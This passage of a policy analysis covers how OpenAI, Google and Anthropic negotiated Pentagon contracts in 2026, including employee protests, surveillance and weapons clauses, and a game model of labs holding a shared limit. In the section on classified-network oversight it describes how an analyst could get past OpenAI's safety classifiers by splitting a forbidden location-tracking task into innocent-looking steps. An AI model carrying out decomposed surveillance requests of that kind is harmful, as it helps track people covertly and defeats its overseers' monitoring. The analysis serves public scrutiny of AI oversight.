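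OpenAI meanwhile gained military users. On 1 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that the Pentagon was adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil. Workers with access may not use ChatGPT regularly, but the potential audience is about as large as QuitGPT's claimed membership.

### The size of the penalty

The app data are consistent with OpenAI losing perhaps one or two per cent of its American users, and possibly much less. The clear evidence of that loss covers only four days. QuitGPT's count suggests that active interest in the boycott lasted until about April, but it is not evidence that people stayed away from ChatGPT for that long. Business customers have not measurably penalised OpenAI for its deal or rewarded Anthropic for its refusal.

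A loss of that size could still exceed the few million dollars at which OpenAI valued the contract. If a tenth of the cancellations QuitGPT claimed were real, and those customers would each have paid $20 a month but stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $36 million. A lab that considered only the immediate revenue from such a contract might therefore decline it. But the sum is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, and a lab that expects larger military contracts later, or fears being designated a supply chain risk itself, has much stronger reasons to sign.

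## How employees reacted

Customers who left ChatGPT in protest cost OpenAI very little. Employees could in principle do more damage, because frontier labs rely on researchers who are hard to replace. In 2018, Google's staff helped end a military contract. In 2026, staff at several companies urged their employers to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but all the employers signed.

### The protest against Project Maven

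In 2018, Google employees discovered that their company was quietly analysing drone video for the Pentagon under Project Maven. About 4,000 signed an internal petition and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that they objected to Google being in the business of war and feared that AI could lead to deaths on the battlefield.

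Google's management defended the contract at first. In mid-May, reports such as Fortune's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018) made the resignations public. About three weeks later, Google published its AI Principles, which included a pledge against weapons. It let the contract expire in March 2019.

Google gave up little by making this concession. The contract was small, and the company only had to decline to renew it, which is easier than breaking an agreement. Senior defence officials criticised Google for failing to support national security while it continued to work in China, but it kept its access to Pentagon business.

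### Support for Anthropic at rival companies

In the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. These were essentially Anthropic's two limits. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the signatories accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other, and said this could work only while staff at each company didn't know their counterparts' views.

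The letter grew quickly, but most people signed too late to influence OpenAI, which reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of Friday 27 February. That day the letter had 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI, according to Lee Chong Ming (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March it had nearly 900, about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI. The organisers verified each signer but accepted former employees, so somewhat fewer were current staff.

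A second coalition, made up of unions and campaign groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, published its own letter on 27 February. Its members included the Alphabet Workers Union, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and No Azure for Apartheid. The coalition asked the three companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms and to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies. Its letter linked Anthropic's cause to an older campaign against the administration's deportations. That link probably brought in experienced organisers but made the demands harder for management to accept.

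More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder. Dean had already criticised mass surveillance in public. In March he and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Prominent people at rival companies were therefore willing to defend a competitor publicly, but asking a court to protect Anthropic from the government challenges their employers much less than asking them to give up a contract.

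Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Staff dissent may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to amend the contract, but customers were protesting in the same week, and it is impossible to separate the effects of the two.

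### Google's April agreement

Google's employees had two more months to influence their company. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, used them to write a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues reviewed it, and the senior staff never replied.

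On 27 April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. AFP reported that the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. About a third of the signatories stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Google signed its classified agreement at almost the same time, so the letter probably arrived after management had settled the terms. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat, because Google had not announced it internally. The number of signatures later rose to about 1,000.

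Several employees resigned over the following months. Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a senior leader in Android security, left the same month and criticised Google's military ties and its retreat from environmental commitments, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, resigned in October. According to a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews, he said Google seemed to have little knowledge of how the Pentagon used its AI and no power to veto those uses.

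Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public and formally resigned in October. The deal was one of her reasons, but *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that her doubts began with Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel.

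Liguori won a concession from Google. Its employment contracts prohibited staff from disparaging the company, even after they left, and she broke that rule in public. In early November, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). That makes future protests safer, but it did not change what the Pentagon may do with Gemini.

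### How many employees objected

The table compares four petitions with Google's mid-2025 headcount of about 187,000. Google was much smaller in 2018, so the signers of the Maven petition made up a larger share of its staff than the table shows.

| Petition | Signatures from Google | Share of 187,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Against Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | 2.1% |
| Joint letter with OpenAI staff, by March 2026 | About 800 | 0.4% |
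| Against classified work, by May 2026 | About 1,000 | 0.5% |
| For protection from layoffs, July 2026 | 4,500 | 2.4% |

The share of employees who signed was probably higher at OpenAI, which had several thousand employees. If it had 5,000, its 100 or so signatures would be about 2%. But the joint letter did not stop OpenAI either.

More than 99% of Google's staff signed neither military letter, but that does not mean they approved of the deal. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the contract or even the letter, because nobody at Google discussed either through internal channels. Other employees were afraid to sign, and some had no objection. There is no equivalent count of staff who favour defence work, because they had little reason to organise when management was already doing what they wanted.

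### Why the 2018 protest succeeded and the 2026 protest did not

According to a Fortune analysis from May 2026, tech workers had lost much of the influence they had in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune she thought layoffs and cost-cutting had made staff less willing to take risks, particularly as companies hoped that AI would replace some engineers. Google had also closed the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that employees used to organise against Maven.

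Liguori told Breese that when she shared news articles about Project Nimbus on internal channels, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language.

Yet these obstacles did not prevent a large petition for layoff protections. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) describes union leaders delivering it to Pichai in July. It had more than four times as many signatures as the letter against classified work. Union organising would have helped, but Google's staff could evidently still act in large numbers. Many of them seem to have cared more about their jobs, or to have thought it safer to raise that issue.

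The job market also explains less at DeepMind, where much of the opposition was. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, union supporters there told Steinhorn (2026) that the company has not laid anyone off in years and worries about losing researchers. These supporters have a reason to describe their position as strong, but AI researchers are clearly harder to replace than most engineers.

Leadership's aims had also changed. By 2026 Google had spent several years rebuilding its military business and had removed its pledge against weapons. After the agreement, management told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Employees were now asking Google to reverse a strategy, whereas in 2018 they could ask it to live up to the kind of company it said it was.

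Refusal had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 the likely penalty was criticism from officials, but in 2026 the government had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing the same terms. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted them. A few hundred signatures and a handful of resignations did little harm compared with such a designation.

Maven was a specific project, so the employees assigned to it could refuse. But Gemini is a general product, and an engineer who improves its reasoning also improves it for the Pentagon. The engineer cannot withhold that work without refusing to work on Google's main product.

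Two cases are not enough to say how much each of these changes mattered. What Google stood to lose by refusing and the change in its leaders' aims look most important, because they would have led Google to sign even if the April letter had attracted as many names as the Maven petition. The letter may have attracted fewer names because organising had become harder.

Turner blames individuals more than circumstances. He thinks that Dean, whom Google badly needed, could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. Dean and Hassabis had both signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The agreement contains no binding limits, so Turner guesses that Dean made no such threat. But management may have heard a threat and ignored it, or Dean may have judged that he could do more by staying. Turner concludes that society cannot rely on principled employees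 to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

### Whether military work deters recruits

Prospective employees could also put pressure on the labs by refusing to join them. There is little public evidence on whether applications fell or departures rose after the deals. The closest evidence is a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*).

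The researchers recruited people through university departments, professors and student forums on Reddit, and told them the survey would help teachers understand students' views of the job search. Respondents listed the companies they had applied to, ranked what mattered to them in a job, and then said how concerned they would be about five possible uses or effects of their work, including military use. If someone was concerned about an issue and had applied to a company involved in it, the researchers showed them examples of the company's conduct and asked whether this changed their decision.

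The main results cover 90 respondents who were in their final year or had recently graduated, 61 of them Canadian and 29 American. They ranked pay highest among the six listed considerations and ethics lowest. Forty-eight percent had no concern about military use of their labour, while 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Among men, 58% had no concern, compared with 30% of other respondents.

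Concern did not reliably change what people did. Among respondents who had a concern and had applied to a company involved in the matter, 55% said they were now less likely to apply there. That figure combines all five issues and measures what people said after reading about a company's conduct, which may differ from what they would do with a job offer. Several who worried about military use said their decision would depend on what their own team would work on. Others argued that the company would hire someone else if they refused. Labs use the same argument to justify signing contracts that a rival would accept.

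Some respondents welcomed defence work. One said it would "feel patriotic, satisfying, and fulfilling". This view was more common and more strongly held among the Americans. A lab that accepts military contracts will therefore lose some applicants and attract others.

The sample is too small to represent all students, and 30% of it is only about 27 people. Two thirds were Canadians, who may feel differently about working for the US military. The survey covered large technology firms such as Alphabet and Amazon, so the results are weak evidence about the experienced researchers whom frontier labs compete to hire. Still, based on these results, a lab's managers have little reason to fear that a Pentagon contract will leave them short of junior engineers.

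### The attempt to form a union

Some DeepMind employees in London concluded that they needed a permanent organisation. In early May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed seeking union recognition. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* describes this as DeepMind's British workers voting to unionise, but the staff as a whole had not voted.

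*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) lists the employees' demands. They wanted Google to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The union said the campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini.

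Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported on 20 May that DeepMind had declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks. On 12 November, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official accused management of treating the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. The ballot would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people.

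Even if the unions win, they might not gain a say over military contracts. DeepMind's management argues that they could negotiate only about matters such as hours and holiday, and Google said their original request was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". In that case, employees would gain the right to refuse projects only if Google agreed to it or a strike forced it to agree. Liguori believes that the labs could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models, but she did not suggest that one was near.

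Unions made their most definite gain in Parliament. A new law gives them a right to enter workplaces, and Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### Whether employees can carry a limit from one lab to another

Competition law may prevent competing labs from agreeing on common terms for a customer. Their employees talk to each other, move between companies and often have similar views, so they might hold every lab to the same limit without any agreement between managers.

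The joint letter was meant to show employees that they had allies elsewhere. The student survey suggests that this can matter. Although 30% of respondents were concerned about military use, only 17% thought people in their field shared the concern, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. People who wrongly think they are alone will be reluctant to speak, and a public list of names can show them that they aren't.

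Pichai and Altman, however, each needed to know what the other would do, and they could not learn that from a staff letter. A letter would have reassured them only if a lab that signed with the Pentagon could expect to lose so many employees that signing was not worthwhile. The five resignations described here were spread over about eight months and two companies. Turner had not joined another AI company by the time he explained his decision, so his departure had not strengthened a more restrictive rival. None of the letters came from staff at xAI, which was the first of the labs to accept the Pentagon's terms for classified work.

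An older pledge had a better chance of working. In December 2016, more than 100 employees of companies including Google, Twitter and Salesforce promised not to help build a registry of people by religion or assist in mass deportations, according to Fortune (2016). They were promising only to withhold their own labour, so they did not need their employers' agreement. A government would have needed engineers to build a registry.

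The same kind of promise could cover custom military work in 2026, such as software to control drone swarms or a model trained to choose targets. If engineers at every frontier lab refused such projects, no lab would gain much by accepting one, although the Pentagon could still hire defence contractors. Employees have much less control over a finished model that the military runs on its own network. To limit that use, they would have to stop work on the model itself, and no group of employees at a frontier lab has yet shown it could do this.

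## Whether contract terms can bind a military customer

Employees cannot control what the military does with a finished model, so a lab that wants to limit the model's use has to rely on the contract and any technical controls the contract lets it keep. A term binds the military only if it forbids something the military might otherwise do and the lab can discover a breach and act on it.

No lab has published its full contract with the Department of War. OpenAI has released extracts, journalists have reported parts of Google's agreement, and most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's terms comes from its lawsuits. Biddle also obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of which the government had heavily redacted.

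### The terms OpenAI published

The extracts that OpenAI published begin by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. The restrictions that follow mostly refer to the law or to the department's own rules.

Under OpenAI's contract, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause applies only where another rule already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve a weapon that attacks without a human decision. The clause may not restrict the system's use in a weapon approved this way. The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for realistic testing, which has some value because OpenAI can object to a breach of its own contract but could hardly enforce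 an internal Pentagon policy.

The February text's surveillance terms required any handling of "private information" in intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes and Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs the intelligence agencies. They also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that such wording is not a complete prohibition and leaves the company's leaders room to manoeuvre (Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*). Monitoring for a stated purpose, or with an official's approval, might count as constrained.

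The legal authorities may not restrict much either. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, said that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had a legal memo finding that the activity complied with such authorities.

OpenAI says that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that a later change could not loosen the limits. The published extracts only partly support this. They date Directive 3000.09 only in the sentence about testing, and the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance clause identifies statutes by the year Congress passed them, which does not normally exclude later amendments. An unpublished section may settle the question, but if none does, the department could widen what the contract allows by rewriting its own policy.

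OpenAI lists three more protections: the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI has full discretion over the safety stack (the refusal training, filters and classifiers around the model), and its security-cleared staff stay involved. The published contract language contains none of these. They may well be in the agreement, as OpenAI maintains, but outsiders cannot check important details, such as whether OpenAI may tighten a filter over the department's objection.

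### The amendment on surveillance

After the customer backlash, Altman asked Emil Michael to rework the contract, and OpenAI published two new clauses on 2 March. Under one, which begins "Consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

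The mention of commercial data matters because the February text covered only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that this wording would have left the department free to use location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. Amodei wanted to prevent the analysis of such records more than any other use, so the amendment brought OpenAI's terms much closer to Anthropic's.

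The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for a search that is aimed at foreigners but also covers Americans. "Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban follows from the law, or that it extends only as far as the law does. On the second reading, the department could still analyse any records it may lawfully buy, although the clause on commercial data makes that reading hard to defend.

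OpenAI also said that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Neither of the two published clauses contains this exclusion, so its legal force is unclear.

The scope of the exclusion is also uncertain. According to Jack Poulson, OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command on the day of the announcement. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract is compatible with the announcement. But Cyber Command and the NSA are close, and Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both. If the exclusion applies only to agencies, a command with its own analysts could do similar work.

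It is also uncertain whether OpenAI and the Pentagon ever signed the amendment. Axios' sources said on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not signed it. OpenAI's website presents the clauses as part of the agreement. In September, its spokesman told Biddle that "our signed agreement" reflects the company's restrictions, but he listed only the three original red lines and did not mention purchased data. Neither side had released the full contract by then. There is no public proof that the amendment is in force, but it probably is, since the Pentagon never disowned it and OpenAI would take a serious risk by describing terms that did not exist.

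### What Google accepted and what Anthropic wanted

Google's terms are public only through a leak to the news site The Information. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relays The Information's account, which came from one person familiar with the deal. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It lists domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, as uses the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for".

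Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this phrase has no legal weight. It shows the Pentagon that such uses would be unwelcome, but they would not breach the contract. OpenAI's clauses, by contrast, use "shall not", the ordinary wording of a contractual duty.

Google also accepted that the agreement gives it no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and it agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it alone controls its safety filters. On this evidence Google's terms are clearly weaker, but the comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI chose which of its clauses to publish and Google did not choose what leaked.

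Anthropic asked for outright bans on its two forbidden uses, even if the law allowed those uses. Neither a change in department policy nor an official's view of what oversight was "appropriate" would have altered the bans. As worded, these were the strongest limits that any of the three companies sought.

Anthropic's existing restrictions had a legal weakness. Claude reached the military mainly through other companies' platforms, and according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it was those companies that agreed to the usage policy. If a military unit had broken the policy, Anthropic's claim might have been against a partner such as Palantir, not the department.

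### What a supplier can see on a classified network

A company that sells AI over the internet can normally examine how customers use it. On a classified network, the military or a contractor may run the model behind a security barrier, and the supplier can see only the usage it has arranged to monitor.

Anthropic had arranged to see almost nothing of how the military used Claude. It stressed this in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, to rebut the charge that it might sabotage Claude during a war. It also means that Anthropic could not have policed its own red lines.

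OpenAI says its arrangement allows it to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, because it runs and updates its own classifiers, which are small models that examine users' prompts and the main model's answers. These classifiers should catch an explicit request to track Americans, but they are less likely to catch a forbidden task that an analyst has divided into innocent-looking steps. For example, the analyst could ask the model to clean a table of phone locations, group the phones by overnight location, and then list those near a certain address. A classifier also cannot detect what the analyst does with the answer, or where the data came from unless the prompt reveals it.

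The cleared staff might supply some of that context. According to Biddle, OpenAI's contract document of 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the commands that run operations, and to help officials set up and use the system. Whether those engineers may also inspect its use is secret, and the government redacted the document's entire "System Oversight" section. An engineer who saw a breach could report the details only to people with the right clearance, so OpenAI's leaders might learn little. Shoker said the contract's vague wording would let those leaders avoid lying to employees if the Pentagon used the model lawfully without their knowledge.

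The papers released on Google and xAI have no oversight section. This does not show that those companies lack oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

Under the July 2025 contracts, all four labs could receive briefings on missions and threats, and they agreed to take part in simulated exercises with the Pentagon. These can show a lab how officials intend to use its model, but not how they used it on a given day.

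A supplier can also ask the military how it has used the supplier's technology. Anthropic did so after the Maduro raid, and Michael's memorandum justifying the company's designation as a supply chain risk listed that questioning as one of the reasons. Other suppliers may therefore conclude that it is safer not to ask.

The strike on the school in Minab shows that a supplier may know little about how its product was used, even after a disaster. Amnesty International reported more than 150 deaths, and several investigations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk missile. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, but he maintained that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision.

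To confirm that, Anthropic would have needed to know whether Claude had proposed the school as a target, what information it had relied on, and how an officer had checked the proposal. The military holds those records. If Claude did contribute to the error, Anthropic cannot find the fault and correct it in a later model unless the military shares what it knows. An officer who approved the wrong target after a hurried check would still have made the final decision, so the strike could have complied with Anthropic's terms.

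### Whether technical controls protect better than text

OpenAI answers most of these problems with Katrina Mulligan's argument that technical controls protect better than written prohibitions. In a LinkedIn post that Glover quotes, she added that the department had told OpenAI it could build the model however it wanted and refuse whatever requests it wanted, as long as it did not govern military operations through a usage policy.

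Technical controls have some advantages over contract terms. A clause can be enforced only after someone notices a breach and complains, whereas a model that refuses a request prevents the use without anyone having to notice. A refusal also stops careless or ignorant users who have never read the contract.

But OpenAI can keep its technical controls only because of contract terms that it has not published. If the department could demand changes to the filters, as it reportedly can with Google's, the controls would last only until the first serious disagreement.

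There is some evidence that the department did want to change how the model behaves. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government signed a version of the contract with the same number on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal.

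OpenAI says the document was a draft, that OpenAI rejected the language, and that the department agreed to remove it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final, signed contract, withdrew that confirmation within hours, and later said the document was not the final version. The Pentagon added that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading about testing and refining these models, but the government redacted its text.

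If OpenAI's account is right, the episode is partly reassuring, because the company refused and the department gave way. But that account is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's claim that the department was not asking OpenAI to modify its models' behaviour, unless she meant only the negotiations in late February. If the account is wrong, OpenAI promised a model that seldom refuses and then told the public that the model's refusals would protect them.

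A military model can have a low refusal rate for legitimate reasons. ChatGPT's consumer version declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a model that did the same would be useless to a targeting officer. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that its commercial models might refuse. Which requests a military model still refuses matters more than how many, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a list for its military models.

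Anthropic's published constitution for its ordinary Claude models, a 79-page description of the values it wants them to have, tells them to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model trained on this document might refuse to spy on Americans, even on a network that Anthropic could not monitor.

Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, cites Anthropic's admission to TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the only real constraints in the dispute were contractual. The military models may have kept some of the same values through training, but Anthropic has published no equivalent document for them.

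### Location records bought from a broker

The differences between the contracts are clearer in a specific case. Suppose a military analyst has phone location data, bought from a data broker, on several million Americans. The analyst asks a model to find everyone who attended a series of protests and work out where they live.

Buying the data is lawful and already routine. The Department of Defense acquires large amounts of commercial data, including people's locations, according to the digital rights group EFF. Other rules might still forbid the military from targeting protesters, but suppose the department's lawyers have found a purpose they consider lawful.

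Under OpenAI's February terms, the department could argue that openly sold records are not "private information" and that a search with a stated purpose is not "unconstrained". The March amendment would defeat both arguments, because the search deliberately tracks Americans with commercially acquired data. The department's best remaining argument would be that the file is not "identifiable" because it contains device numbers but no names. That argument is weak when the search is meant to find people's homes. The amendment would give much less protection if the analyst were looking for foreign agents in the same file.

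Google's reported terms would not prevent the search, because it would count as a lawful government purpose and the statement that Gemini is "not intended" for mass surveillance creates no duty. If Gemini refused to run the search, the department could ask Google to adjust the filter.

Anthropic's ban would cover the search if "mass surveillance" includes the analysis of purchased records, as Amodei clearly meant it to. The department would probably dispute that definition, but the issue would arise only if Anthropic learned of the search. One analyst working on a secret network leaves few traces that a supplier could find.

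### A drone that picks its own target after a policy change

Suppose the department rewrites Directive 3000.09 so that it no longer requires human judgment for a certain kind of drone. A contractor then builds a drone that selects and attacks vehicles by itself, using a commercial model to decide which vehicles are hostile.

OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law or policy requires human control, so as worded, the change would remove whatever protection the clause had offered. OpenAI would reply that the contract preserves the 2023 policy. Even if it does, that would keep the policy's tests and approvals but would not put a person in control of each attack.

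The restriction to the cloud would limit military use more. Militaries want autonomous drones partly because an enemy can jam the connection to a human operator, and jamming would also cut off a model in the cloud. OpenAI's terms therefore exclude some of the most useful autonomous weapons, but not drones that stay connected. Glover quotes a source who told The Verge that much of the work of identifying and tracking targets takes place in the cloud anyway.

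Under Google's terms, the result would depend on what counts as "appropriate" oversight. According to The Decoder, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center points out that the phrase does not necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. After the policy change, the department could say its new rules define appropriate oversight, and Google would have no veto.

Anthropic's ban would still forbid the drone, since it never depended on the directive. Anthropic would also be more likely to find out about the drone than about the location records. A weapon takes months to develop and involves contractors, test ranges and budgets, and engineers might need the supplier's help to make the model work. The department would probably also have to announce the new policy or risk a leak.

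The table shows how a dispute over either use would probably proceed.

| Contract | Who decides if the use is allowed | Who would know | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The department's lawyers, but OpenAI's filters can refuse individual requests | Military users; OpenAI's cleared staff, if a classifier flags the request or an engineer notices it | Tighten the filters, object, or end the contract and switch off the service |
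| Google, as reported | The department | Military users; Google has no known means of monitoring | Object, but it has no veto and must help adjust filters on request |
| Anthropic, on the terms it wanted | The department in practice, although its policies would not change the ban | Military users, and perhaps the contractor that runs the platform | Object or withdraw from the contract, but it cannot switch off a model already in operation |

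### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract, like any other, if the government broke the terms. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, accepts that OpenAI's technical limits are significant but argues that the company's freedom to walk away is its only means of forcing the government to comply. Anthropic had assumed it had the same freedom, but after it offered to leave on good terms, the government designated it a supply chain risk.

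Even without the threat of punishment, termination would be a weak remedy. The supplier has to discover the breach first, and by then the military has already carried out the surveillance or the attack. The supplier must also be confident that the use broke the contract, which is difficult when the clause depends on department policy and the evidence is secret. If it terminates the contract, it loses its income and whatever influence its filters and engineers had, while the department can turn to another lab.

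The government's position is much stronger. According to Anthropic's brief, federal procurement rules already let agencies end a contract whenever doing so is in the government's interest, issue stop-work orders, direct changes within a contract's general scope, and negotiate with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor. OpenAI, by contrast, has described a right to leave only if the department violates the terms.

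A supplier may not be able to leave quickly. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he also warned Anthropic to be helpful during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Hegseth announced that the company would keep serving the department for up to six months. Anthropic had already promised a smooth transition, so the government never had to carry out the threat. A supplier that wanted to stop immediately because it believed the military was breaking the law could expect a harsher response.

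OpenAI has more practical power than Anthropic had, because it runs the service itself and could shut it down. That power would be most valuable if the department seriously breached the contract during a war, but using it then would also be most dangerous for the company. Even if the contract entitled OpenAI to leave, the department could accuse it of wartime sabotage, which the department had wrongly feared from Anthropic.

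A lab that found a possible breach would therefore have good reason to accept the department's interpretation of an ambiguous clause, or to complain privately. OpenAI expects to discuss such issues in a working group the department planned to form with the frontier labs and cloud providers. A private complaint might work if the department still needed the lab's model and could not easily replace it. Each new supplier the department approves for classified work makes such a complaint easier to ignore.

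## Whether rival labs would keep a shared limit

The department can ignore one supplier's complaint if another will do the work, so a limit is much more likely to hold if every lab insists on it. But each lab could then win business by accepting terms that its rivals have refused. Whether it accepts them depends on what it would gain, what it expects the others to do and how the government treats a lab that refuses.

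### Two labs and one contract

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They show how the decision works and are not estimates of anyone's profits.

Two labs must each refuse or accept a military contract with no restrictions, without knowing what the other will do. The contract is worth 10 to a single supplier, or 5 to each lab if they share it. If both refuse, the government gives in with probability p and they share a contract that contains their limits, so each can expect 5p. A lab that refuses alone gets −2, because it loses the work and angers the government. If both accept, each gets 5 but loses 2 in reputation, which leaves 3. A lab that accepts alone gets the full 10 but loses r in reputation for undercutting its rival.

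The table shows what a lab receives under three sets of assumptions.

| The lab | Its rival | p = 0.8, r = 3 | p = 0.8, r = 7 | p = 0.2, r = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Refuses | Accepts | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Accepts | Refuses | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Accepts | Accepts | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When r is 3, a lab does better by accepting than by refusing, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 4 if the rival refuses, and 3 instead of −2 if the rival accepts. Both labs therefore accept and get 3 each, although each would have got 4 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to refuse would not help, because each lab would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

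When r is 7, accepting alone yields only 3, so a lab will refuse if it expects its rival to refuse, though it will still accept if it expects its rival to accept. This is an assurance game, in which labs can sustain refusal if they trust each other enough. If a lab thinks its rival will refuse with probability q, refusing is worth 4q − 2(1 − q), or 6q − 2, while accepting is worth 3 whatever the rival does. Refusing is better only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the government punished a lone refuser more harshly, so that refusing alone yielded −10 instead of −2, q would have to be above about 93%.

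Suppose a third lab accepts the contract whatever the other two do. The government then needs the other two less, and p might fall to 0.2. Refusing together is now worth only 1 to each of them, less than the 3 from accepting, so the joint refusal fails even if they trust each other completely. In practice, the third lab would also take a share of the contract, but a lab that accepted after it would be criticized less than one that accepted first. If the later lab received half the contract and the damage to its reputation fell to 3, it would get 2, which is still more than 1.

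When r is 7, joint refusal is worthwhile only if p is above 0.6. The labs therefore need good reason to think the government will give in, as well as good reason to trust each other.

### How the example compares with 2026

Before xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, the government might well have given in to all four labs. Claude was the only model on its classified systems, and a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. But officials insisted that they would not compromise on "all lawful use", and they could threaten to compel a lab to supply them. xAI's acceptance then gave the department at least one possible replacement for any company that refused.

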